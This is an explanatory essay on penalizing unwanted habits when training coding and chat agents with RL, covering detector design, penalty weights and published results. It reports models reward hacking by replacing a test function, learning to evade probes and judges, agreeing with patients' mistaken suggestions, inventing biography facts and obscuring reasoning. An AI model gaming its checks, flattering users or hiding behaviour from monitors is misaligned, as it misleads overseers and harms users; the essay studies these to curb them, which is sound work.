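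The developer can test the definition by having two people label the same pages separately. Suppose each marks 20 of 100 pages as leaky, and they agree on 90 of the pages. That sounds impressive, but two people marking 20 pages each at random would agree on about 68. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{0.90 - 0.68}{1 - 0.68} \approx 0.69$$

They could then discuss the ten disagreements, amend the definition and try again on new pages. Some disagreement may remain whatever they do. Baldo and colleagues cite a study in which psychiatrists agreed poorly when rating chatbot answers, even with a shared rubric.

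Baldo and colleagues have a language model write the definitions during training. Every five training steps, the model reads 32 rollouts and looks for faults in those that scored above their group's average, since training already discourages the others. Its instructions require each fault to be concrete, narrow enough not to penalise good replies, and recognisable from a single reply and its conversation. The model must also find the fault in at least two groups.

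Judging one reply at a time is awkward when a habit is only a problem if it is frequent. As Baldo and colleagues point out, starting a reply with "Okay" is harmless unless most replies start that way. The same is true of mentioning goblins. A detector that flags every instance pushes the habit towards zero, even if the developer would be happy with an occasional mention. One alternative would be to apply the penalty only when, say, more than two of the eight rollouts in a group show the habit.

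The definition should also specify when the habit counts as a fault. Cosine's *Training for Vibe*, about the company's coding agent Lumen Outpost, describes switching behaviour signals on and off depending on the context. For example, a detailed plan is essential for a complex codebase migration but a nuisance when fixing a typo.

Cosine also treats conciseness, tone and the timing of updates mainly as penalties, because a reward for conciseness could make the model too terse. With a yes-or-no detector, a penalty and a bonus of the same size have the same effect. Giving each clean rollout a bonus of 0.2 is the same as giving the whole group 0.2 and deducting it from the rollouts with the habit, and subtracting the group's average removes the shared 0.2. The choice matters when the signal is a scale, because a bonus that keeps growing as replies get shorter encourages the model to keep cutting,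 while a penalty can stop once a reply is short enough.

### Collecting examples

The developer needs real examples of the habit and of near misses. For leaks, the near misses would include file limits, necessary instructions and slogans that the client requested. Examples from the model being trained are best, since the detector will judge that model's output.

The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), about a coding agent from the Chinese technology company Kuaishou, describes how the developers read sampled rollouts by hand and turned recurring failures into criteria, each with an explicit trigger and scope. For example, one criterion covers agents that don't run the relevant existing tests after a fix, but it doesn't apply if the project has none.

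Kuaishou then trained a judge model on human labels, after discarding any that the evidence didn't fully support. Clear examples should make the boundary easier to learn. But a developer who also removed ambiguous cases from the test set would overestimate the judge's accuracy, because the agent will produce many such cases during training.

### Choosing a detector

#### Text rules and classifiers

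A text rule takes the least compute and is the easiest option to inspect. In *Perceive, Interact, Reason* (2026), which trains agents for spatial reasoning, the reward falls by 1.5 if a word repeats at least 10 times and by 3 if it repeats at least 20 times. A similar rule could count how often an agent mentions goblins.

Rules work poorly for leaks. *Long-MDR* (2026), about training research agents, uses Jaccard overlap to catch repeated searches. This measure is the number of words two texts share, divided by the number of distinct words across the two. On the accountants' page, the useful notice "Add up to 20 files" has an overlap of 3/7, or 0.43, with the instruction "Limit it to 20 files". The leak "Designed for clients over 70" has an overlap of only 3/13, or 0.23, with "Many of our clients are over 70, so keep it simple". So any overlap threshold that catches the leak also catches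 the useful notice.

A small classifier trained on labelled pages could do better and would be fast, but it might learn shortcuts, such as flagging any line that begins "Designed for". The developer would also need new labels whenever the habit changed form.

#### A rubric for instruction leaks

A language model with a rubric suits leaks best, because it can compare the page with the conversation. For each line on the page, the rubric might ask:

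1. Which instruction or remark, if any, does the line repeat or respond to?
2. Would a visitor who had never seen the conversation miss the line?
3. Did the client ask for this text to appear?

The detector flags the line if it has a source in the conversation, visitors wouldn't miss it if it were removed, and the client didn't request it. If the model is unsure about any of these conditions, the detector doesn't flag the line.

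| Line on the page | Source in the brief | Would visitors miss it? | Requested? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Add up to 20 files" | "Limit it to 20 files" | Yes | No | Pass |
| "Designed for clients over 70" | "Many of our clients are over 70" | No | No | Leak |
| "Click Merge to merge your files" | None | No | No | Pass |
| "Your receipts stay on this computer" | "Run it entirely in the browser, no server" | Unsure | No | Pass |

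The line about the Merge button is clutter, but the detector doesn't flag it because it has no source in the brief. A developer who wanted to discourage such clutter should write a separate penalty, since a detector for "bad copy" in general would be much harder to check. The detector for this penalty needs the later messages as well as the brief. Otherwise it would miss "PDF only, no Excel export", which responds to a request the firm made after seeing the first version.

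The detector should quote both the line and its source. *OPD Before RL* (2026) used a similar safeguard against answers that merely claimed to satisfy a rubric. A keyword search flagged suspicious answers, and a judge rescored them and quoted the supporting text. The paper used this method to re-examine training rollouts, not to penalize them, but it could also serve as a detector. A simple program could check that both quotations exist, to catch any the judge invented.

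Screening before judging saves money but misses some leaks. If the screen catches 90% of leaks and the judge confirms 90% of those, the combined detector finds 81% of all leaks. Baldo and colleagues save time in other ways. They use a fairly small model as the judge and have it check every active penalty in one pass, while a larger model writes new penalties in the background.

### Measuring hits and false alarms

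The detector's *hit rate*, $\rho$, is the share it flags among rollouts with the habit. Its *false-alarm rate*, $\varphi$, is the share it flags among rollouts without the habit. If the leak detector flags 80 of 100 leaky pages and 2 of 100 clean ones, then $\rho = 0.8$ and $\varphi = 0.02$. With so few pages, the true hit rate could plausibly be anywhere from 71% to 87%, and the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 7%.

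These rates must be measured per page, because the penalty applies to the whole rollout. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of harmless lines would have about a 26% chance ($1 - 0.99^{30}$) of raising at least one false alarm on a page of 30 harmless lines, if its errors were independent.

False alarms also make up a larger share of the penalties as the habit becomes rarer. If 5% of 1,000 pages have leaks, the detector correctly flags 40 pages and wrongly flags 19. Once only 0.5% have leaks, it correctly flags 4 and wrongly flags about 20, so most of the penalized pages are clean.

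Even a low false-alarm rate can do damage if the errors fall on the same kind of text. Suppose there are two false alarms in 100 clean test pages, and both are among the 10 pages that mention a file limit. The rate is 2% overall but 20% for those 10 pages, and training could teach the agent to leave out file limits. The developer should measure false alarms separately for each important type of near miss.

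Faulty software can cause false alarms too. Kuaishou found that about 16% of KAT-Coder's early rollouts contained at least one failure caused by the *sandbox*, the isolated environment in which the agent runs its code. A penalty for tool errors could easily have punished the agent for some of these failures. Repairs reduced the sandbox's error rate to below 2%.

### Setting the weight

In the odds model of how habits spread, a habit grows because its rollouts earn $\Delta$ more reward on average than the others. The penalty costs rollouts with the habit $\lambda\rho$ on average and costs the others $\lambda\varphi$. The habit's remaining advantage is:

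$$\Delta' = \Delta - \lambda(\rho - \varphi)$$

The habit declines only if this is negative, which means:

$$\lambda > \frac{\Delta}{\rho - \varphi}$$

With $\Delta = 0.1$, $\rho = 0.8$ and $\varphi = 0.02$, $\lambda$ must exceed $0.1/0.78$, or about 0.13. The table shows how long the penalty would take to reduce a habit from 89% of rollouts to 5%, with $\eta = 1$.

| Weight $\lambda$ | Remaining advantage $\Delta'$ | Steps to fall from 89% to 5% |
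|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | +0.022 | Never; the habit keeps growing |
| 0.13 | −0.0014 | About 3,600 |
| 0.20 | −0.056 | About 89 |
| 0.50 | −0.290 | About 17 |

A weight just above the threshold is almost useless, and it could actually be below the threshold if the detector's hit and false-alarm rates were measured inaccurately. If the true hit rate were 71% and the false-alarm rate 7%, $\lambda$ would have to exceed 0.16. A weight of 0.2 or more would be safer.

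Before adding the penalty, the developer can estimate $\Delta$ by comparing the rewards of rollouts with and without the habit on the same tasks. Suppose leaked lines raised the content-quality grade in the *WebCoder* reward by one level, adding 0.026 to the reward. With the same detector, a weight above about 0.033 would be enough to outweigh that gain.

A penalty's weight should be small enough that the agent still scores higher by succeeding with the habit than by failing without it. If passing the tests earns 1 point, all the penalties together should subtract less than 1. Baldo and colleagues try to avoid penalizing the same fault twice by having a language model reject any new penalty that overlaps with an existing one. This doesn't seem to have worked perfectly, since five of the 20 penalties in their counselling run concern unnecessary explanations of symptoms or of why a technique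 works. If four of these were active together, a response could lose 2 points for a single explanation.

*Long-Horizon RL Needs Muon* (2026), which trains software-engineering agents, instead caps the total penalty for each turn at 0.25. Before the cap, a tool error deducts 0.5 and an overlong response deducts up to 0.5. The cap protects the task reward, but a tool error already reaches it, so an overlong response in the same turn adds no further penalty.

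All of this assumes that training leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Suppose eight rollouts are equally good and one of them has the habit. After the division, that rollout's advantage is −2.65 whether the penalty is 0.01 or 1, so the developer can't weaken the penalty by lowering $\lambda$. Baldo and colleagues omit the division, as do *Long-MDR* and Cursor.

Developers need a different approach for costs they want to limit rather than eliminate. *Introducing SWE-2* (Cognition, 2026) describes a coding model trained with the reward $R = S - \lambda C$, where $S$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and $C$ is the cost of the rollout. Cognition sets a separate $\lambda$ for each effort level, based on how much extra spending at that level improved the original model's performance. For example, if another dollar raised the success rate by about 4 percentage points, $\lambda$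 would be about 0.04 per dollar. The agent would spend another dollar only if doing so raised its chance of success by more than about 4 points.

Applied Compute, which trained the SWE-Check model with Cognition, based its penalty for delay on data about when users gave up. Those users were staff testing the product, who may be more or less patient than customers.

### Failed rollouts and the location of the penalty

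Developers disagree about whether to penalize failed rollouts. The behaviour penalties in the *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* apply whether or not a rollout succeeds, which makes sense for faults that annoy users either way. Penalizing failures is riskiest on tasks where every rollout fails, because the task rewards are then equal and the penalties alone determine which rollouts training favours. On these hard tasks, an agent could learn to make fewer tool calls just to avoid tool errors.

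Kuaishou counteracts this by giving failed rollouts some credit for finding the right files and passing some of the tests. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), which covers two models trained partly on coding, describes a more direct remedy, a penalty of 0.1 if the agent stops before making a minimum number of tool calls.

*TreeFlex* (2026), which trains agents for search and software tasks, takes the opposite approach and applies its process penalties only to successful rollouts. This avoids rewarding failed rollouts for lacking the habit, but it weakens the penalty. If a quarter of rollouts succeed both with and without the habit, the threshold for $\lambda$ in the earlier example rises fourfold to about 0.51.

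Sometimes a habit is a fault only in failed rollouts. *Long-MDR* penalizes agents that give up after very few tool calls, but not those that quickly find the right answer. However, its total reward can't fall below zero, so the penalty can affect only failures that earned partial credit or a bonus.

For instruction leaks, the penalty could reasonably apply to every page that renders, because visitors can read a leaked line whether or not the order form works.

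The developer must also decide whether to penalize the whole rollout or just the part with the habit. Cursor says that when a rollout contains hundreds of thousands of tokens, the final reward doesn't reliably show where something went wrong, which later led the company to try textual feedback. Laguna's developers apply a penalty of 0.05 to each token in a step that caused a tool error, and deduct 0.1 for a malformed call only on the last turn. They keep the amounts small so that the test results still dominate. A leak detector that quotes the offending line would allow similarly precise penalties, although the agent may have planned that line many steps earlier.

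### Watching the rate during training

If $f$ is the share of rollouts that the detector flags, the developer can estimate the true rate of the habit, $p$:

$$p = \frac{f - \varphi}{\rho - \varphi}$$

When the leak detector flags 10% of pages, about 10.3% have leaks. When it flags 2%, there may be no leaks, because false alarms alone would produce that rate.

People still need to read new samples, because the detector's hit rate can fall as the model's wording changes. If the model paraphrased the brief more freely and $\rho$ fell from 0.8 to 0.3, the threshold for $\lambda$ would rise to about 0.36. A weight of 0.2 would then no longer stop the habit, even though the detector might flag fewer pages than before.

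A penalty works best if it is added before the habit becomes universal, because it cancels out when every rollout in a group receives it. If 99% of rollouts show the habit, about 92% of groups of eight contain no clean rollout to favour.

The developer also has to decide when to drop a penalty. Baldo and colleagues do so when none of the rollouts in a step triggers it. This requires a detector with very few false alarms, since even a 2% false-alarm rate would produce about ten flags in each of their batches of 512. Counting the habit is still worthwhile after the penalty is dropped. In the story-writing run, their system added a penalty for excessive length at step 25, dropped it, and added it again at step 45.

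### Cursor's practice with Composer 2

According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, Cursor trained its commercial coding agent with a reward for solving the task, auxiliary rewards for coding style and communication, and penalties for poor use of the product's tools. One penalty was for creating to-do list items and then leaving them unfinished.

Unfinished items should be easy to detect because the list is structured data that a program could check at the end of the rollout. But the agent could avoid the penalty by ticking off work it hadn't done or by never making a list. Cursor doesn't describe its detector or report whether the agent did either.

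Cursor also watched for new habits during RL and occasionally added rewards to deal with them. It saw the model put reasoning in code comments and stop using any tool except the terminal. Cursor doesn't say whether it penalized these habits or rewarded the alternatives, or how large the rewards were.

Coding models from companies other than Cursor also overuse the terminal. Choudhury, Baronio and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing SWE 1.6* that a preview of Cognition's earlier coding model tended to use shell commands instead of its own tools, so users had to keep approving commands by hand. Kuaishou's developers list the same habit among KAT-Coder's failures. A rule could detect the extreme case by checking whether every tool call went to the terminal. Reasoning in comments is harder to detect. A long comment might explain a difficult algorithm to future programmers, so the detector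 would have to read it.

Cursor's length penalty has no detector and applies to every rollout:

$$C(x) = \frac{(1+kx)^{1-q} - 1}{k(1-q)}$$

The input $x$ is a weighted sum of six quantities: thinking tokens, tokens in tool calls, tokens in tool outputs, tokens in the final message, the number of tool calls and the number of turns. The constants $k$ and $q$ control how sharply the curve bends. When $q = 0$, the formula reduces to $C(x) = x$, so every extra unit of effort adds the same amount to the penalty, but when $q$ is above zero, each extra unit adds less than the one before.

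Cursor doesn't publish its values for $k$ and $q$. With $k = 1$ and $q = 0.5$, the formula becomes $2(\sqrt{1+x} - 1)$. A short rollout with $x = 3$ has a penalty of 2, and a long one with $x = 99$ has a penalty of 18. The long rollout uses 33 times as much effort but gets only 9 times the penalty. One more unit of effort would add about 0.47 to the short rollout's penalty and 0.10 to the long one's. If the task reward were at most 1, Cursor would have to scale these penalties down. Multiplying them by 0.02, for instance, would give deductions of 0.04 and 0.36.

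Cursor and Cognition both have sensible reasons for the shape of their penalties. Cursor uses a curve to model impatience, reasoning that users notice extra effort more on an easy task than on a job that takes hundreds of tool calls. Cognition instead increases its penalty linearly with cost, to reflect what users actually pay.

### Behaviour constraints in KAT-Coder-V2.5

Kuaishou's rules are more explicit than Cursor's, although it doesn't publish their weights either. Passing all the tests carries the most weight. Seven constraints then discourage:

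- repeating the same text in the reasoning and the reply
- garbled or illegal characters
- tool calls with missing or incorrect parameters
- tool calls placed inside the reasoning
- repeated calls to the same tool in one turn
- too many parallel tool calls
- temporary scripts, logs and other debugging files left behind after the task

Most of these can be checked with text rules or simple counts. For example, the harness marks a failed tool call, so a program only has to look for the marker. The rule about repeated calls needs a more careful definition. An agent that reads five files at once calls the same tool five times in one turn, which the rule on parallel calls may allow. The two rules conflict unless the one on repetition covers only redundant calls, and the published description leaves this unclear.

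None of the seven constraints covers instruction leaks or reasoning in comments. For behaviour that depends on context, such as whether the agent tested a fix properly, Kuaishou uses a judge model with a rubric. The untrained judge didn't apply the rubric strictly enough, so Kuaishou trained it with RL on rollouts that people had labelled. When a rollout contains real violations, the judge's own reward is:

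$$r_{\text{judge}} = \frac{\text{real violations found}}{\text{all real violations}} - \mu \times \text{false alarms}$$

When a rollout contains no violations, the first term of the judge's reward is 1. The weight $\mu$, which Kuaishou doesn't disclose, applies only to the judge and is separate from any penalty on the coding agent. Suppose $\mu = 0.25$ and a rollout has two violations. A judge that finds one of them and reports one false alarm gets 0.5 for the violation it found and loses 0.25 for the false alarm, so its reward is $0.5 - 0.25 = 0.25$. A higher $\mu$ should make the judge more cautious, so it would report fewer false alarms but probably miss more violations. The published description doesn't give the finished judge's hit rate or false-alarm rate, so outsiders can't calculate how heavy its penalties on the agent would need to be.

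## Do targeted penalties work, and what else do they change?

A penalty can almost eliminate the behaviour it targets when the detector never makes a mistake. With realistic detectors, results vary a lot between training runs. Most controlled tests concern reward hacking in small models, because a program can check whether a model cheated. The best evidence about stylistic habits comes from chat models.

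### A benchmark with a known loophole

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2025) compared several ways to stop a model from cheating in *Steering RL Training*. They trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with four billion parameters, on medium and hard problems from the programming site LeetCode. A correct solution earned 3 points, and usable code earned 0.5. The environment checked each solution by calling a function named run_tests, which the prompt mentioned. If the model wrote its own function with that name, that function replaced the real tests, so the model could earn full marks without solving the problem.

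Before training, the model cheated or tried to cheat in 0.09% of its answers. When nothing discouraged cheating, it found the loophole within about 80 to 100 training steps. After training, it cheated in 79% of evaluation cases. In another 14%, it solved the problem but replaced the tests anyway.

The researchers tried two corrections. One deducted 3 points from each rollout that a detector flagged, which cancelled the reward for correctness. The other discarded flagged rollouts, so they had no effect on the update. They ran each setup three times with different random seeds, because chance events early in training can change the outcome.

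With a detector that was always right, the penalty reduced cheating to about 0%, and discarding reduced it to 0.9%. Both methods also produced models that solved more problems than one trained without the loophole. The researchers hadn't expected this and couldn't explain it.

Discarding cheating rollouts was less effective because it removed the reward for cheating without discouraging it. The model kept writing its own test functions in rollouts that didn't count as full cheating, and as this became more common, some cheating occurred too. Cursor had a similar problem when it discarded broken tool calls.

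The gap between discarding and penalties widened with less accurate detectors. The researchers simulated some of these detectors by randomly flipping a share of correct verdicts. They also tried a *probe* (a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity) and a language model acting as judge. Across all detectors, cheating rose above 20% in four runs that used discarding but in only one that used a penalty.

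However, when the detector was inaccurate, penalizing the solutions it flagged harmed coding performance more than discarding them. At the same detector accuracy, models trained with discarding solved about 2.3 percentage points more problems. The penalty applies to the whole answer, so penalizing an honest solution by mistake also discourages the good code in it, while discarding that solution only removes it from training.

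The language-model judge illustrates this trade-off. During training it was right only about half the time, but it caught roughly 85–95% of the cheating. Using it to apply a penalty still gave some protection, although the model learned much less about coding. When the researchers used the same judge to discard rollouts, the model learned to cheat in two of the three runs.

### Why a detector that is 90% accurate can fail

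One of the three runs with a simulated 90% accurate detector learned to cheat despite the penalty. Average rewards help explain why. A successful cheat earns 3.5 points before any penalty. Suppose the detector flags 90% of cheating answers and 10% of honest ones, and the model can solve a particular problem honestly in a share $s$ of its attempts. The average rewards are then:

$$\text{cheating: } 3.5 - 0.9 \times 3 = 0.8$$

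$$\text{honest attempt: } 0.5 + 3s - 0.1 \times 3 = 0.2 + 3s$$

Cheating earns more reward than honest work whenever $s$ is below 0.2. The model initially solved about 20% of its training problems on average, so its success rate on many individual problems would have been lower. On a problem it could never solve, the penalty would have to exceed 3.75 points before cheating earned less than an honest attempt. A penalty that large would also take more reward away from honest answers that the detector flagged by mistake.

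The same reasoning suggests that easier problems should weaken the incentive to cheat. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) tested this in a follow-up experiment in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, with ten runs per setup. Without any detector, all ten runs learned to cheat on the hard problems, but only six did on an easier set that the model initially solved 49% of the time. Cheating also began about 70 steps later on average on the easier set. At the initial solve rates, cheating would earn about 2.4 points more than an honest attempt on the hard set and 1.5 more on the easier one.

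### A less encouraging follow-up

In their 2026 study, Wong and colleagues also cast doubt on the earlier success of imperfect detectors. When they trained for 400 steps instead of 200, most runs still learned to cheat if the penalty relied on a basic probe or judge. Simulated detectors that made random errors did as well as or better than these probes and judges, even when they were no more accurate.

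A detector's accuracy before training is a poor guide to how well it will work as a penalty. Random errors have no pattern for a model to learn, but a real detector tends to repeat its mistakes, so RL can reinforce the kinds of answer it misses. For example, several judges did about equally well in a test before training, but the more capable ones usually stayed more accurate during training. The model trained with the strongest judge eventually solved 19.4% of problems, compared with 12.7% for the one trained with the original judge.

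The smaller number of runs in the 2025 study may explain part of the difference. If 30% of runs fail, there is about a 34% chance that all three runs will succeed. The probes also differed. The 2025 probe was trained on examples of cheating in this environment, while the basic 2026 probe was trained on other data.

Wong and colleagues trained a probe on cheating from three earlier runs, and it suppressed cheating both in repeats of those runs and in seven new ones. In the new runs, though, the model's internal activity still shifted in ways that lowered the probe's scores. The result is fairly encouraging for targeted penalties, because a developer who has already noticed a habit can collect examples of it.

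The penalty's weight also involved a trade-off. Penalties worth half the correctness reward didn't stop the cheating. When the penalty was worth twice the correctness reward and the deduction was proportional to the detector's score, 40% of runs collapsed into giving only incorrect answers. This is an extreme case, but it shows that a penalty can dominate training when it is large compared with the rest of the reward.

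Checking the finished model with another judge may not reveal that the judge used for the penalty has failed. In three runs, that judge lost 43% of its accuracy during training, and three judges that played no part in training lost 30–34% of theirs on the same runs.

### Adding penalties as new habits appear

The experiment by Baldo and colleagues is closer to the problem of unwanted style. Their system keeps adding penalties for new faults during training and drops any that no rollout triggers. The rest of the reward comes from a *preference model*, which is trained on people's choices between pairs of answers.

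They compared this method with training on the preference model alone. External benchmarks scored the quality of the counselling replies from 1 to 6 and of the stories from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Preference model alone | With evolving penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Counselling quality, best point | 3.69 | 3.92 |
| Counselling quality, late in training | 3.39 | 3.84 |
| Story quality, best point | 58.9 | 62.1 |
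| Story quality, late in training | 56.0 | 60.8 |
| Preference score for counselling, late in training | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Preference score for stories, late in training | 12.19 | 10.93 |

Training on the preference model alone produced higher preference scores but worse answers. Adding the penalties lowered those scores somewhat but kept most of the improvement in quality. The largest gain in counselling was on the scale for natural, unformulaic communication, where the late score rose from 2.52 to 3.66.

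The penalties also made the listed faults less common. In counselling, over 90% of replies from the model trained without penalties had at least one of the 20 faults, and the average reply had more than four. With penalties, the average was below two. This comparison is a little circular, because the penalties used in training came from the same judge that counted the faults.

The quality scores are more independent, although the language model that proposed the penalties also graded the benchmark conversations. Baldo and colleagues had two other models grade the same conversations, and their scores showed a similar or larger improvement. A bigger limitation is that each comparison in the table uses only one training run per method, and Wong and colleagues found large differences between runs. Still, the improvement appeared in both tasks, and again when the counselling model was trained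 on longer conversations.

#### What the penalties removed

The clearest evidence for the effect of a particular penalty concerns the word "Okay". Without penalties, the share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. With evolving penalties, the share grew in the same way until the system added a penalty that explicitly covered the word. The system was already penalizing other kinds of padding by then, but those penalties evidently hadn't stopped this one.

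Two of the faults resemble instruction leaks. In counselling, the system penalized unprompted commentary about the conversation, such as "I want to stay with X as the goal". In the stories, it penalized repeating a line from the prompt as a refrain. The language model found both faults without being told to look for leaks. A similar system might therefore find leaks on websites if it could compare each page with its brief.

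Some of the most common faults in counselling became much rarer but persisted at low rates until the end of training. These included telling patients that they had reached an insight, asking several questions at once, and opening with filler. Several rarer faults, such as constant asides between dashes and reassurance that an exercise wouldn't be a burden, disappeared within a few steps.

### Why a habit can persist at a low rate

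A penalty can teach the model only when some rollouts in a group receive it and others don't. If a habit appears in 1% of rollouts, the chance that a group of eight contains at least one example is:

$$1 - 0.99^8 \approx 0.077$$

So only about 8% of groups contain the habit, and the rest give no signal about it. A penalty therefore works more slowly as the habit becomes rarer. The table applies the earlier growth equations in reverse, with $\eta\Delta' = -0.1$.

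| Fall in the habit's rate | Simplified model | Equation with the factor $p(1-p)$ |
|---|---|---|
| From 50% to 5% | 29 steps | 62 steps |
| From 5% to 1% | 17 steps | 208 steps |
| From 1% to 0.1% | 23 steps | About 2,260 steps |

If the second equation is roughly right, a developer could remove most of a habit quickly and still see traces of it when training ends. But the equation doesn't explain the pattern that Baldo and colleagues found, because it predicts that the rarest habits should be the slowest to disappear. Their groups of 16 do little to change that prediction, since only about 15% of them would contain an instance of a habit with a 1% rate.

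A better explanation may be that the preference model rewarded the common faults more, which made them common. Suppose asking several questions at once raises the preference score by 0.2 in most conversations but by 0.7 in a few. A penalty of 0.5 would discourage the habit in most conversations, but the habit would still increase the total reward in the rest. The rarer faults may never have raised the score much, so the same penalty easily outweighed the gain.

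Some of the rare faults may also have been declining already. Two of them involved needless explanations of why a technique works, which earlier penalties covered in slightly different words. Others might have become rarer even without a penalty, because the system looks for new faults in just 32 rollouts at a time and will sometimes notice a habit when it is unusually frequent by chance.

The faults may not have vanished, either. If a habit occurs in 1 of every 1,000 rollouts, a batch of 512 will often contain no example of it. The system would then drop the penalty for that habit, as it dropped the one for overlong stories too early.

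If a trace of the habit remains, a developer could compare the rewards of rollouts with and without it in the few groups that contain both. If rollouts with the habit still score higher after the penalty, the penalty's weight is too low for those tasks. If they score lower, training probably has too few examples of the habit, and the developer could use larger groups or more prompts that tend to bring it out.

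### What the detector doesn't cover

A penalty can discourage only the behaviour its detector can catch. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that penalising detectable misconduct can leave a model with misconduct the detector can't catch. A developer who then checked the model with the same detector could wrongly conclude that the problem was gone.

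This is a serious risk, but Ward and colleagues didn't measure how often it happens in practice. They deliberately chose tasks and detectors that would produce it.

Penalties work much better when the detector covers every form of the behaviour. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter model on arithmetic puzzles that it could solve or cheat on, and they had the information needed to identify cheating. Penalties reduced cheating to below 20% while the model's real performance continued to improve. Larger penalties also reduced cheating on two other sets of coding problems, from 38% to 15% on one and from 14% to 3% on the other.

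Ward and colleagues used a version of the same puzzles, but their detector recognised only one form of cheating. The models also differed, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that a detector's coverage can matter more than the size of the penalty.

Their alternative, called *gradient routing*, uses the detector without changing the reward. They add two sets of parameters to the model. Ordinary rollouts update both sets, but flagged rollouts update only one, which they remove after training. The model gains nothing by avoiding detection, and they hope most of the unwanted behaviour will be in the set they remove.

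On the arithmetic puzzles, this method nearly eliminated cheating and raised the share of problems solved by about 16 percentage points over the starting model. However, it often improved performance on the intended task less than penalties did. The parameters developers remove can also contain useful skills.

### Side effects

#### Avoiding legitimate cases

A model can learn to avoid anything that resembles the penalized habit, even something useful such as a notice about a file limit. Allowing a certain amount of the behaviour before the penalty applies can reduce this risk.

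*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), about training models to write image captions, uses such an allowance for expressions of uncertainty. A caption that never admitted doubt would be misleading when part of the image was unclear, but a model can also hedge constantly to avoid being marked wrong. The method multiplies the reward by this factor:

$$e^{-c\,\max(0,\; n - n_{\text{free}})}$$

Here $n$ is the number of hedges, $n_{\text{free}}$ is the number allowed, and $c$ controls the strength of the penalty. The allowance depends on length, and a typical caption of 150–300 words is allowed one to three hedges. If $c$ were 0.1, a caption two hedges over the allowance would lose about 18% of its reward.

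This would work better for goblin metaphors than for instruction leaks, since even one leaked remark can embarrass a client. For leaks, the developer would do better to exempt useful notices in the detector's rubric.

#### Substitute habits

When one habit is removed, another that serves the same purpose can replace it. In one of Ward and colleagues' toy tasks, the reward favoured certain harmless filler words, and the detector recognised all but one of them. Under a penalty, the model switched to the word that the detector missed.

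Baldo and colleagues saw something similar when they tried to correct the preference model itself. They added about 15,000 pairs in which the preferred answer had none of the listed faults, then used the corrected model as the reward. The quality of the counselling still rose and then fell without evolving penalties. When they used evolving penalties, the system found mostly different faults.

One new fault was a reply so short that it seemed dismissive, such as "Night." on its own. Many of the original faults involved padding, so the corrected preference model may have learned to favour brevity too strongly. Developers should therefore check for changes in the tone or length of answers, as well as counting how often the penalized habit occurs.

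#### Wider changes in style

In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) fine-tuned a language model with a length penalty. The model learned to complete its task in fewer tokens by expressing the same meaning more briefly, even when this made its language less like human writing. It also came to prefer shorter phrasings in types of sentence that hadn't appeared in training.

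Clark and colleagues suspect that pressure to be concise helps explain why recent AI writing can be hard to follow. Their experiment supports this as a possible cause but doesn't show how much it contributes in commercial models. A penalty on one specific phrase would probably change a model's style much less than a length penalty, which affects every sentence. Still, a developer who uses a length penalty to make an agent less long-winded should check that its messages remain easy to read.

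#### Changes in reasoning

*Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, a 2025 research note, reports that penalizing a word only in a small model's final output also made the word rarer in its reasoning. The tasks were artificial and larger models may be less affected, but the result suggests that a penalty could make it harder for developers to trace a habit through the model's reasoning.

### How far the results apply to harmless habits

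In some ways, a harmless habit should be easier to remove than reward hacking, because a far smaller penalty could outweigh the gain from it. Cheating in the LeetCode benchmark could add 3 points to the reward, while a leaked line might add only a few hundredths of a point to the *WebCoder* reward.

An agent can stop leaking instructions just by leaving out a line, which most agents can already do, but a model that stops cheating has to solve a hard problem to earn the same reward, and it may not be able to.

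Unnecessary text is harder to detect than cheating, though, because a program can catch cheating by running the real tests, but no such test shows whether a visitor would miss a line of text if it were removed. The damage from false alarms is also easier to overlook. Wong and colleagues could see it in the number of problems solved, but a page without a useful notice might still pass every test.

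They also tested two behaviours closer to matters of style. In one environment, a medical chatbot got partial credit for agreeing with a patient's mistaken suggestion. In the other, a model could raise its score by filling biographies with invented facts. Both behaviours are more harmful than an odd metaphor but, like one, depend on the content and wording of an answer.

A basic probe penalty didn't reduce the chatbot's agreement with mistaken patients or the hacking in the biographies. The researchers then made the detectors more sensitive, included easier problems and used a stronger judge. With these changes, a judge-based penalty reduced the agreement to the level of a model trained without the faulty incentive and fully suppressed the hacking. A penalty that fails at first may therefore work once the developer improves the detector and the training tasks.

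The benchmarks are a poor guide to the right weight for a style penalty. Both studies of the LeetCode loophole used the version of GRPO that divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group. Rewards in those groups often differed by several points, so the weight still mattered. In a group of equally good websites, the rewards would differ mainly by the penalty, and its weight would matter much less.

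The counselling and story experiments are the closest match for harmless habits, but their preference models rewarded many of the faults. Coding rewards often don't depend on style, so a habit that began in pretraining or SFT may earn little reward. A modest penalty could then be enough to correct it, although there appears to be no published before-and-after test of this in a commercial coding agent.

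The acceptable rate of the habit is partly a product decision. If an agent builds a million pages and 1% contain a leaked instruction, 10,000 pages are affected. Most users would probably not notice a goblin metaphor at the same rate.

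## What can be done instead of a penalty, or alongside it?

A penalty lowers the reward for a habit without giving the model an example of what to do instead, and it cancels out when every rollout in a group has the habit. Developers can get around both limits by correcting the model at the moment it goes wrong, or by changing the examples it learns from. They can also try to train a broader disposition, such as writing with the reader in mind, and hope the habit fades as a result.

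### Hints at the faulty turn

In a rollout with hundreds of tool calls, one call to a tool that doesn't exist barely changes the final reward. The agent gets a "Tool not found" error and carries on. Cursor trained Composer 2.5 to avoid such mistakes with a method it calls targeted textual feedback:

1. Find the turn in which the model called the missing tool.
2. Insert a short hint into the context at that turn, such as "Reminder: Available tools…" followed by the list.
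3. Run the model with the hint in its context and record the probabilities it gives to each possible next token. The missing tool becomes less likely and valid tools become more likely.
4. Take the hint away and train the model to move its probabilities towards the recorded ones, for that turn only.

The same model serves as teacher and student, and only the teacher has the hint. The rest of the rollout still gets its ordinary reward.

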